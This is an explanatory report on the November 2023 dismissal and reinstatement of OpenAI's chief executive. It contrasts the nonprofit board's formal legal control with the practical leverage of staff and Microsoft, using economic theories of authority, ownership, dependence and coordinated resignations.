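# Formal control and practical leverage in nonprofit-owned AI labs

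## What the charity controls on paper and what the company holds

A nonprofit-owned AI lab is a company that develops artificial intelligence under the legal control of a charity. The best-known example is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started it as a charity in 2015, and since 2019 it has done most of its work through for-profit companies that the charity controls. The charity's directors can choose and dismiss the people who run the business. In November 2023 they dismissed Altman, the chief executive. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

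Other labs have tried related designs. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, gives a body of trustees the right to elect most of its board. Under any such arrangement, the legal right to dismiss a company's leaders may give little power if other people control the staff, the money and the computers, as OpenAI's directors found.

### A corporation with no owners

In an ordinary company, the shareholders own the business and elect a board of directors, a small group that hires the chief executive and makes the largest decisions. If the shareholders dislike the results, they can vote the board out. A charity has a board but no shareholders. OpenAI, Inc., the charity at the top of OpenAI, is a Delaware nonprofit corporation whose founding papers are attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for the California attorney general. Under those papers, no one can own the corporation. It has no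 stock, and its income and assets may not benefit any private person. If it closes, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another charity or to government.

The directors still owe fiduciary duties, meaning the loyalty and care that people owe when they manage property on behalf of others. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, explain that OpenAI's directors owe these duties to the charity in light of its charitable purposes. The founding certificate gives the purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public. Later tax filings describe it as building general-purpose AI that benefits humanity. A director who believed the chief executive was steering the company away from that purpose, but kept him on because investors liked him, would be failing in the job. State and federal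 regulators are responsible for enforcing these duties, but *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a shorter version of the article, expresses doubt that officials with depleted budgets could do so well.

### How the charity controlled the business

The charity set up a company because donations would not cover its costs. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to spend billions of dollars on talented people and on compute, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Investors and employees in the company, which OpenAI called "capped-profit", could earn returns up to a fixed multiple. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the cap would go to the charity.

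By November 2023, the charity, or nonprofit parent, was the sole owner of OpenAI GP LLC. That company was the general partner of a holding partnership, so it ran the partnership while the other partners only put in money. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the partnership pooled the interests of the charity, the employees and the investors, and it owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company. Microsoft owned the rest, 49 percent according to Aprill and colleagues. OpenAI GP LLC was also the manager of OpenAI Global. In this report, "the operating company" means the for-profit business as a whole.

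The charity's control therefore came from its right to manage, and it did not depend on a majority of the shares. Aprill and colleagues inferred from a tax filing that the charity's own interest in the partnership was half or less. Investors agreed to this in writing. Their paperwork warned them that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to, and that they would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The three scholars, who know this kind of drafting well, called the result "belt and suspenders". (In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the layers with a simpler structure, in which OpenAI's *Our structure* puts a renamed OpenAI Foundation in control of a public benefit corporation.)

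### The rules for removing people

OpenAI's charity has no shareholders. Under its bylaws, which took effect in January 2016, the sitting directors are its only members, and only members can elect or remove directors or amend the bylaws. The founding certificate, from a month earlier, had instead provided for no members. Under either document, nobody outside the board had a vote.

The bylaws allowed up to seven directors. Members could remove any director at any time, with or without cause. They could do this in writing, without a meeting or prior notice, if enough of them signed to win the vote at a meeting with everyone present. On a board of six, that meant four signatures.

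The rules were stricter when the directors acted as a board. The board could remove any officer, again with or without cause, but a special meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director by phone or email, and a decision without a meeting required every director's written consent. A majority that wanted to dismiss a chief executive who was also a director therefore had to either give him two days' notice of the meeting or get his written consent to the dismissal.

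Four directors could use the members' power to remove the other two from the board without warning, by signing their removal. The four would then be the entire board and could dismiss the chief executive by unanimous consent.

That is a reading of the 2016 text, and it is less certain that the directors took exactly this route. Confino's *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (2023) described a meeting that the board's chair did not know about in advance. There is better evidence for the majority's power itself. Lungo's *Non-profit motives*, an article from the time of the crisis, described the same right to add or remove directors if a majority agreed. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk in 2026, also thought a simple majority of the charity's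 board could dismiss the chief executive under the rules of the time.

Three directors left during 2023. According to a WIRED article republished by AIPressRoom, their departures left three executives and three outsiders on the board. The outsiders therefore needed at least one executive's signature to reach the required four.

### What the business and Microsoft held

None of these rules gave the charity direct possession of what a lab needs to operate. In 2019, when the capped-profit company had around 100 people, OpenAI noted that it employed most of the organisation's staff. By November 2023 the headcount was about 750. Revenue also came in through the business. According to *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, which the analyst Ben Thompson wrote for Stratechery during the crisis, the year-old ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users and over $1 billion in revenue.

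The business relied on Microsoft for computing. Microsoft had committed $13 billion, but much of that had not yet reached OpenAI, either as cash or as credits for Azure, its cloud service. Confino called Microsoft's option to withhold computing an "even bigger trump card" than anything the venture capital funds could threaten. Microsoft had no seat on the charity's board, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of Altman's dismissal about a minute before the public did.

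Microsoft could also use the technology without OpenAI. According to Stratechery, it had a perpetual licence to all of OpenAI's intellectual property, including source code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of intellectual work. The charity's board had the right to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, so in principle it could one day deny Microsoft access to new technology. But in November 2023 that right covered only systems nobody had yet built, and Microsoft already had a licence to the existing models.

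*Formal control* is the legal right to decide, such as the right to appoint and remove directors or to dismiss a chief executive. *Practical leverage* is the ability to make a decision go through or fail, regardless of the legal documents, by making others worse off or withholding what they need. The charity's directors had formal control of OpenAI. The employees, Microsoft and Altman had a great deal of practical leverage. Altman also had a vote on the charity's board, but none of this leverage came from a board vote.

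People who studied the same documents in the first weeks drew different lessons. Thompson accepted that the directors were entitled to fire Altman and were arguably doing their job, but concluded that they "ultimately had no leverage" because OpenAI lacked the capital to be independent. Aprill and colleagues thought the structure was sound and the directors had probably done their duty, but wrote that Altman seemed to have gathered so much power "that he was in charge and not the board".

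Thompson's version is too strong. Only the sitting directors could elect or remove directors, so nobody could restore Altman without their signatures, which is presumably why the matter took days of negotiation. Because Altman's supporters needed the directors to use this legal right, it gave the directors some leverage, though less than his supporters had.

### The five days

In mid-November 2023 the board consisted of Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the website Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted 4–0 to remove Altman. The vote took place on 16 November, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, and OpenAI announced the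 dismissal on Friday 17 November. The four also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Over the weekend the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch, and late on 19 November Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. By the evening of 20 November more than 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to reinstate Altman under a new board. Its members were Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to stay.

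### Where the evidence comes from

For two years, most of what the public knew about those days came from unnamed sources in the press. In 2024 Musk, who had given the charity $38 million in its early years, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying its mission. Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) lists among them partial depositions (sworn testimony given outside the courtroom) by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley.

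Lawyers still assembled the trial record to win a case about something else. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how Musk's side used the events of 2023 mainly to attack Altman's credibility, citing testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner. The exhibits therefore probably cover whether Altman was honest with his board more fully than how the directors expected the staff or Microsoft to react, which neither side had much need to prove.

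The witnesses also had motives that could have shaped their memories, and they gave their depositions in 2025, some two years after the events. Former directors, defending a heavily criticised decision, testified that they had removed Altman for a pattern of behaviour concerning his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman, who told the court he believed himself trustworthy, was defending his job, because Musk had asked the court to take him off the board. Messages from November 2023 deserve more weight than later accounts of them, and so does testimony that cuts against the witness's own preferences. For example, AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* reports that Murati testified that Altman had sown distrust among senior executives, but also acknowledged that she had wanted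 him to stay on as chief executive.

The trial ended without a ruling on any of this. Two claims reached the jury, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, with time limits of two and three years. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) examined, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. The judge's remark about the "substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, quoted in The Ringer (2026), therefore referred only to timing. Neither the jury nor the judge decided which witnesses to believe about November 2023. A verdict on the merits might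 not have settled who controlled OpenAI either, because the claims were not about that.

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Coverage from May 2026, including the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, reports his announcement but no filing, and it is unconfirmed whether an appeal is pending.

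## How a legal right to dismiss can lose its force

OpenAI's directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal failed within five days. Economists and sociologists have written since at least the 1960s about people who have the right to decide but still do not get their way. Some of their theories apply to boards that know too little to use that right well, and others to boards that know what they want but depend too heavily on the people they would have to defy.

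### A board that knows too little

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Formal authority is the same as formal control. Real authority is narrower than practical leverage, because in their model a subordinate gets it by knowing more than the boss, without having to threaten anyone.

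The model has a principal and an agent, such as a board of directors and its management. There are at least three possible projects, which look identical until someone investigates. Some are bad enough that nobody would pick a project at random. The board investigates and, with probability E, learns what every project is worth; otherwise it learns nothing. Management does the same with probability e.

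If the board has learned which project suits it best, it picks that project, whatever management proposes. If only management is informed, it proposes its own favourite and the board approves, because their aims overlap enough that the board expects to do better with the proposal than with a blind choice or no project. If neither side is informed, no project goes ahead. The board always has the right to overrule management, but management's choice still prevails with probability (1 − E)e, where E and e are the probabilities that the board and management, respectively, become informed.

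Here are two boards with the same legal powers and the same well-informed management (e = 0.9). The numbers are invented.

| | Board's choice prevails | Management's choice prevails | No project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed board (E = 0.8) | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Uninformed board (E = 0.1) | 10% | 81% | 9% |

A board loses less by being uninformed when its managers want nearly the same things as it does. Suppose the board's favourite project is worth 100 to the charity's mission and management's favourite is worth 50 on average. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the informed board can expect 80 + (0.18 × 50) = 89, and the uninformed board 10 + (0.81 × 50) = 50.5, a difference of 38.5. If management's favourite were worth 90, the two figures would be 96.2 and 82.9, a difference of 13.3.

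Boards also have reasons to stay ignorant. Investigating takes time, and Aghion and Tirole note that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. Close supervision also gives managers less reason to look for good projects if they expect the board to overrule them.

Managers can also choose what to tell the board. Let β be the value to managers of the board's favourite project, as a share of the value to them of their own favourite. In the model, managers gain from helping the board investigate only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.9 and β is 0.5, they do better by keeping quiet. They would have no such reason for silence if they had the right to make the decision themselves. So when the board and managers have different aims, the board's right to overrule can reduce how much managers tell it. The former OpenAI directors' complaint about Altman's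 candour fits this pattern, though it would fit other explanations too.

The model probably overstates how helpless an uninformed board is. Aghion and Tirole point out that it assumes management's preferred project never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. If a board knows only that one of the candidate projects would do harm, it can withhold approval until managers show that theirs is not the harmful one. This works only if the board can check the evidence. For example, a lab's board might refuse to approve a release until it has seen the safety tests, even if it does not know which release would be best.

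The basic model is not enough to explain what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. In that model, the agent never wants to quit, because no decision by the principal leaves the agent worse off than having no project. OpenAI's directors did overrule their chief executive, but they ran into trouble afterwards because other people could leave.

### What an owner can and cannot keep

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, the economists Hart and Moore (1990) treat a firm as a set of assets whose owner has only one right, to decide who may use them. This right can give the owner influence over people, because workers who need a machine, a building or a client list have a reason to please whoever can shut them out.

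Their example is a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on board. No other customer wants the service, and there are no other yachts nearby. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need both the skipper's permission and the tycoon's business. An even three-way split would give the chef 80, which is less than the cost of learning, so the chef does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain only with the tycoon, because skippers are easy to replace. The chef then gets 120 and learns the cuisine, so the tycoon's ownership leads the chef to act in the tycoon's interest.

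The right to dismiss people gives an owner much less leverage when they can do the same work elsewhere. In November 2023 Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's employees, and it already had a licence to OpenAI's existing models. The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI therefore could not stop people it dismissed from continuing their work at Microsoft.

*A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1991) looks at the same problem from the investor's side. Human capital is "inalienable" because people can always stop working, so they cannot permanently hand over their skills as they could a machine. If the entrepreneur walks away, the investor can take over the physical assets but not the entrepreneur's skills.

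Suppose a project earns 10 in each of two periods, but only if the entrepreneur runs it, and the assets are worth nothing to anyone else. The entrepreneur has promised the investor 8 per period. The first payment is safe, because an investor who is not paid at the end of the period can seize the whole 10. At the start of the second period, there is nothing to seize yet, and the entrepreneur can quit and leave the investor with worthless assets. So the two renegotiate, and the investor ends up with 5 instead of 8, although nobody disputes what the contract says.

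A charity that controls a lab is in a similar position, since the value of its control depends on what would remain if the staff left. If OpenAI's staff had left, it would still have had its code, models, brand and, for a while, its customers, but these lose value quickly without people to develop them.

### Power as the other side's dependence

Advertising agencies own even fewer of the assets that matter to their business than AI labs do. Institutional investors controlled 30 percent of the shares in the agency Saatchi and Saatchi, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Worried about the agency's direction, they tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him.

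In *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, Rajan and Zingales use the Saatchi case to argue that power comes from control of whatever is critical to the business, which may be a person. Saatchi's talent was his own, and it gave him influence over the talent of his colleagues and clients, who had become used to working with him and would have been less productive without him. In an earlier paper, *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Rajan and Zingales describe access to critical resources as a source of power separate from ownership, and sometimes a better way to encourage people to specialise.

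They think the directors of Saatchi and Saatchi acted too late. If the directors wanted more of the profits for shareholders, they should have decided years earlier who reported to whom and which executives saw which clients, so that the firm did not depend on any one person. Most boards leave such matters to management and only appoint and pay the top executives. On this view, OpenAI's directors would have needed to start building their position long before they wanted to use it.

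In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and argues that this power equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. For example, an employee with other good job offers depends less on their current employer.

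For Emerson, power belongs to a relationship, so it makes little sense to call a board powerful without saying over whom. OpenAI's directors might have had a great deal of power over an employee with no other prospects and almost none over Microsoft. Power is also a potential, which becomes visible when one side makes a demand that the other dislikes. Years without open conflict between a board and a chief executive are therefore weak evidence of which would win.

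Emerson lists four ways for the weaker side to reduce an imbalance. Applied to a board facing a powerful chief executive, they are:

- caring less about what the chief executive provides, such as rapid growth;
- finding it elsewhere, for instance by preparing a successor;
- making the chief executive care more about something only the board can give, such as the job itself or the board's approval;
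- closing off the chief executive's alternatives, typically by forming a coalition with the people who might otherwise provide them.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this kind of reasoning to whole organisations in a 1978 book. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, *The external control of organizations*, dependence on a resource comes partly from how important it is, how concentrated control of it is, and how much discretion its holder has in allocating it. OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute in 2023 was a severe case of such dependence.

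### When does a dismissal serve the mission?

A simple inequality can bring these ideas together. It is only an illustration, and nobody has estimated its terms for a real lab. Dismissing a chief executive serves the mission only if

s × q × M > m

where s is the share of the lab's capability that stays, q is the chance that money and compute continue, M is the value to the mission of an intact lab under new leadership, and m is the lab's value to the mission under the present chief executive.

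Suppose the directors think an intact lab would be worth 100 to the mission under someone else and 60 under the present chief executive. They expect a few people to leave, so s is 0.9, and investors and suppliers seem calm, so q is also 0.9. The left side is 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81, which is more than 60. The directors should be willing to dismiss the chief executive, and a chief executive who knows this has good reason to take their objections seriously.

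Now suppose most of the researchers would follow the chief executive out, so that s is 0.3, and the main supplier is wavering, so that q is 0.5. The left side falls to 15. The directors' low opinion of the chief executive and their legal right to dismiss have not changed, but using that right would leave the mission much worse off. A chief executive who can work this out may ignore the board without having to fight it.

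With these values for M and m, s × q must be above 0.6. If q is 0.5, dismissal fails the test even if every employee stays. Either the staff or the supplier can therefore defeat the board alone.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees signed the letter. If they had all left, s would have been below 0.07 by headcount. Even with money and compute guaranteed, the directors could have justified the dismissal only if they thought an intact OpenAI under new leadership would be about 15 times as valuable to the mission as OpenAI under Altman. This calculation is very crude because headcount is a poor measure of capability and some of the employees who signed might not have resigned.

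The condition's largest omission is the possibility of bluffing. The directors must rely on guesses about s and q, and the people who determine those numbers have an interest in making them look low. Quitting hurts employees, and a supplier that has put billions into a lab also loses if the lab fails, so a board that believes every threat will give in too often. The condition also multiplies s by q as if they were unrelated, but a supplier that hires the staff changes both.

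It also treats the dismissal as a one-off. If a board backs down, its next chief executive learns that it can be pressured into backing down again, so holding firm may be worth some damage now. Aghion and Tirole make the related point that bosses who deal repeatedly with the same subordinates can build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, which leaves subordinates free to take initiative on other matters.

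Finally, the condition gives a collapsed lab a value of zero and assumes that the directors would regard this as a loss, which they might not. If they believed the lab was doing net harm under its chief executive, m would be negative, and dismissal would satisfy the condition however many people left. This is an extreme form of Emerson's remedy of caring less, since staff gain no leverage by threatening to leave if the directors would accept the lab's closure. But the directors would also have to consider where the staff went, because closing the lab might not prevent the harm if the same people continued the same work at Microsoft.

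### The "amoral drift" argument

These theories explain how staff and suppliers can defeat a board, but not what goals they will use that power to pursue. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that at OpenAI and Anthropic both groups will push for profit, because the companies have paid them in shares of future profits.

The phrase "amoral drift" comes from a 2017 paper by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies with many small shareholders. Suppose a bidder offers a good price for a socially responsible company and plans to make it more profitable and less responsible. Each shareholder might prefer the company to stay as it is, but no single shareholder decides the outcome, so each feels little responsibility and sells. Boards expect such bids and drop the social commitments themselves to keep bidders away. Many directors also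 believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value. The remedies they discuss, such as shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations, all reduce the power of ordinary shareholders.

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted remedies of this kind, but the chapter's main claim is that they were guarding against the wrong people. Neither company had a scattered mass of shareholders to fear, but both had "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without. Superstakeholders can cripple the company by leaving, whereas an unhappy ordinary investor can sue or sell.

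The companies had little choice but to offer equity, because start-ups rarely have enough cash to pay what scarce researchers and computing are worth. Equity gives staff and suppliers more reason to favour risky strategies with large possible gains, whereas those who are owed only salaries or fixed payments tend to prefer a company stable enough to keep paying them.

In what it describes as speculation, the chapter suggests that in November 2023 the charity's directors were so far from the daily life of the business that they misjudged how employees and Microsoft would react to the dismissal. Employees had had few chances to sell their equity, and after the dismissal outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. According to the chapter, the outcome probably would not have changed if OpenAI had been a public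 benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

This account is persuasive about where the pressure came from, but it probably overstates the role of equity. The executives and clients who followed Maurice Saatchi had power because the agency needed them, whether or not they held shares. Researchers with fixed salaries and offers from Microsoft could also have left OpenAI en masse. Equity can even help a board. Rajan and Zingales recommend shares that employees receive only if they stay, because such shares hold a firm together. At OpenAI, equity gave employees reasons both to stay and to want the dismissal reversed, and threatening to leave was a way to achieve both.

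"Drift" is also an odd word for the OpenAI crisis. Hart and Zingales describe boards that gradually give up their commitments in anticipation of pressure, but OpenAI's directors acted on their view of the mission and lost an open conflict over five days. The theory may fit the years before and after the crisis better than the crisis.

The chapter discusses two options. A company could tie employees' equity to safety results, or it could pay staff in cash borrowed on terms that get worse if it abandons its mission. But according to the chapter, safety is hard to measure, some dangers may appear decades after a three-year share award has paid out, and few investors would buy the debt. The chapter ends by warning citizens who take the risks seriously not to leave the problem to private arrangements.

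Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, had reached a similar view in the weeks after the crisis. His *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he concluded that good governance might help for a time but could not replace public regulation of catastrophic risks. The closest thing to a published reply appears to be a favourable review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend one another's work. A stronger objection would be that "employees" may not be a single party, since each of the 700 who signed the letter had to decide separately, and a researcher who quit alone would have had very little effect on the board.

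## Staff who can leave together

A researcher who resigns from a lab alone gives up pay, shares and familiar colleagues, and the lab carries on. If most of the staff resign in the same week, each gives up less, because their colleagues come along and the shares they leave behind would have lost much of their value anyway. Whether leaving makes sense for one person therefore depends on how many others they expect to leave, which economists call a coordination problem.

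### How a walkout builds

*Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) compares mass resignations to a bank run. In its model, some skilled workers get bad news about their firm and leave. Their departure makes the firm less productive, which lowers the value of everyone else's shares and bonuses, so more people leave. This can happen to a sound firm, and the workers may end up worse off than if they had all stayed. Deposit insurance or a freeze on withdrawals can stop a bank run, but firms have no obvious equivalent.

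Suppose an employee earns $300,000 a year in salary and $500,000 in equity, roughly a typical package at OpenAI in 2023 according to a Business Insider report summarised in Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*. The other numbers are illustrative. The equity loses value in proportion to the share of colleagues who leave. A job the employee has to find alone is worth $400,000 a year, allowing for risk and disruption, and a guaranteed job alongside former colleagues is worth $700,000.

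| Colleagues who leave | Value of staying | Cost of leaving for an uncertain job | Cost of leaving for a guaranteed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $800,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $550,000 | $150,000 | None (gain of $150,000) |
| 90% | $350,000 | None (gain of $50,000) | None (gain of $350,000) |

The employee who has only the uncertain job to go to should stay unless more than 80 percent of colleagues leave. With the guaranteed job, the threshold falls to 20 percent. The new employer does not have to match OpenAI's pay, because even a somewhat worse offer greatly reduces how many colleagues must leave before each person will.

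The example exaggerates one effect. Employees who leave usually forfeit their unvested shares, which they have not yet worked long enough to keep, and this increases the stakes of those who remain. Hoffmann and Vladimirov give the example of a firm with 100 shares that promises 50 more to each of two workers. If both stay, each owns 25 percent of the firm. If one leaves, the other owns 33 percent, which partly offsets the fall in the firm's value.

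Resignations are usually only mildly contagious. Hoffmann and Vladimirov cite an industry study of more than 10 million workers, in which a team's first resignation was associated with a 9 percent higher probability of further ones. Nearly all of a company's staff will walk out together only if a shock reaches everyone at once, they have somewhere to go, and they can see what their colleagues intend. All three conditions held at OpenAI by Monday 20 November 2023.

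### From the first resignations to the letter

Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal on Friday, and three senior researchers followed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. The newsletter SemiAnalysis named Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who had helped lead work on GPT-4, among those who quit. They left before Microsoft publicly offered anyone a job.

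On Saturday night most employees, including Murati, publicly declared support for Altman and Brockman, in what SemiAnalysis called "the night of a hundred hearts". Employees risked little by posting these messages, but the messages showed every employee how many others felt the same way. On Sunday the directors appointed Shear, and Microsoft promised jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow Altman.

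In an open letter published on Monday, staff demanded that all the directors resign and that Altman and Brockman return. According to Mobile World Live, they also asked for two independent directors, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had earlier sat on OpenAI's board. Gulf News quoted the letter as telling the board that Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". Anyone deciding whether to sign could therefore see which colleagues had signed and read that Microsoft had a job for them.

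The number of signatures rose throughout the day. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500. WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported 738 by 5:10 pm Eastern time. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times story in The Irish Times, cited unnamed sources who said that 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed by the end of Monday. *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, a summary of Brockman's later account, gives a figure of about 95 percent.

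### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal four days earlier, also signed. The other three directors still had a majority, but none of them worked at the company.

Sutskever had badly misjudged the staff. In his October 2025 deposition, part of which appears in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He said he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way". The Harvard Law Review chapter on amoral drift could only speculate that the directors had misread the staff, but Sutskever's account of his own misjudgment is sworn testimony.

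Sutskever also described a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but at the time his answer was "definitely 'No'". The staff's threat to leave therefore put much more pressure on him than on a director who could accept the company's collapse.

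At the trial on 11 May 2026, Sutskever said he had reversed his position because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, he added that it "was a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* also applies the phrase to his support for Altman's return.

Sutskever had reasons to present himself this way. When he gave his deposition, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But his account matches his public statement at the time that he regretted his part in the dismissal and wanted to reunite the company. It is also compatible with the Financial Times report that staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides.

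### What the staff stood to lose

Many employees were about to turn some of their shares into cash. Thrive Capital and possibly others had offered to buy shares from employees in an arranged sale, called a tender offer, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Ben's Bites' *Open AI share sale will continue* reports that investors had committed up to $1 billion and that the valuation had more than tripled in eight months. Split evenly among current staff, the full amount would have been about $1.3 million each, but other shareholders could also sell, and some people presumably held far more shares than others.

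The offer was due to close in early December. Fortune (2023) reported during the crisis that the money had not yet arrived and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. The deal's prospects seemed to depend on whether he returned. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected the sale to be cancelled or the price to fall. That night the deal looked safe again because staff were working to bring Altman back. At the end of November, after Altman was reinstated, CNBC (2023) reported that the deal was still on track at around $86 billion.

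Employees also had unvested equity. They would lose it if they left, and if they stayed, its value would depend on how well the company did. Vladimirov concludes in *Financing Skilled Labor* that equity pay raises the risk of contagious departures because each worker comes to depend on the others staying. Paying researchers largely in equity therefore makes it expensive for them to leave individually, but also gives them a strong shared reason to resist anything that might cause others to leave.

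Zhang and Zhong (2026), in *Corporate Governance by Workers*, see an advantage in workers' ability to leave. In their model, workers with unvested equity can tell when a manager is slacking. They then expect their shares to be worth less, so they are more likely to quit. Their departure would also hurt the manager, so the manager works harder, even if the workers don't coordinate.

A threat to leave together can improve how a firm is run only if workers know something useful about the person they are disciplining. OpenAI's employees saw Altman's work more closely than the outside directors did, but most of them probably knew less about the directors' complaint, which concerned his honesty with the board. They also used the threat to protect Altman from his board, whereas workers in Zhang and Zhong's model use it to discipline the manager.

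### Why they signed

Business Insider's interviews are the most direct evidence that money mattered. One employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars were at stake. A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff, and a current employee said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. The interviewees were few and unnamed, they spoke after their side had won, and Sohail reports their views second-hand. Still, they had little reason to invent a motive that made them look greedy.

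Some people at OpenAI have acted against their financial interests. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who later left, gave up his shares rather than sign an exit agreement. Fortune (2024) reported that former employees could lose their equity under such agreements if they criticised the company, although Altman said OpenAI had never taken any back. In 2025 another former employee, Todor Markov, joined a court filing in Musk's lawsuit even though, he told Fortune (2025), much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity. But people who make such sacrifices are unusual, so their cases are weak evidence about the 700 or so others.

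The first resignations are better evidence of loyalty than the letter. Brockman and the senior researchers gave up their jobs while the share sale was in doubt and before nearly all their colleagues had threatened to follow. They could easily have found other work, but that had been true for years, and they had not left before. Employees of the supermarket chain Market Basket showed in 2014 that loyalty to a dismissed chief executive can also be strong without a pending share sale.

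Other employees may have signed because they thought the work was in danger. Staff posted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and one researcher wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", as The Guardian reported. Even employees with no strong feelings about Altman had good reason to want him back if they believed that most colleagues would leave, and each new signature made that belief more plausible.

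Pressure from colleagues is harder to measure. Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pushed to sign. Once nearly all the staff had signed, it was easy to work out who hadn't, and Altman might soon be in charge again. The last few hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of conviction than the first few hundred.

The letter mostly expressed anger at how the board had acted. The staff wrote that the process had "jeopardized all of this work" and that they could not work with people who lacked "competence, judgement and care" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). SemiAnalysis noted that the directors had not explained their decision even internally. Sutskever, who took part in the decision, later testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. A letter meant to remove directors would naturally criticise their conduct instead of mentioning a share sale,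 so its wording cannot rule out financial motives.

Any ranking of these motives is partly a guess without a survey of the signatories. Loyalty probably explains the first resignations best. Money and fear of a collapse are more likely to explain why so many people with different opinions of Altman signed within a day. Signatories could easily have had several motives at once, because his return would protect the equity, the team and the work.

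### Would they have left?

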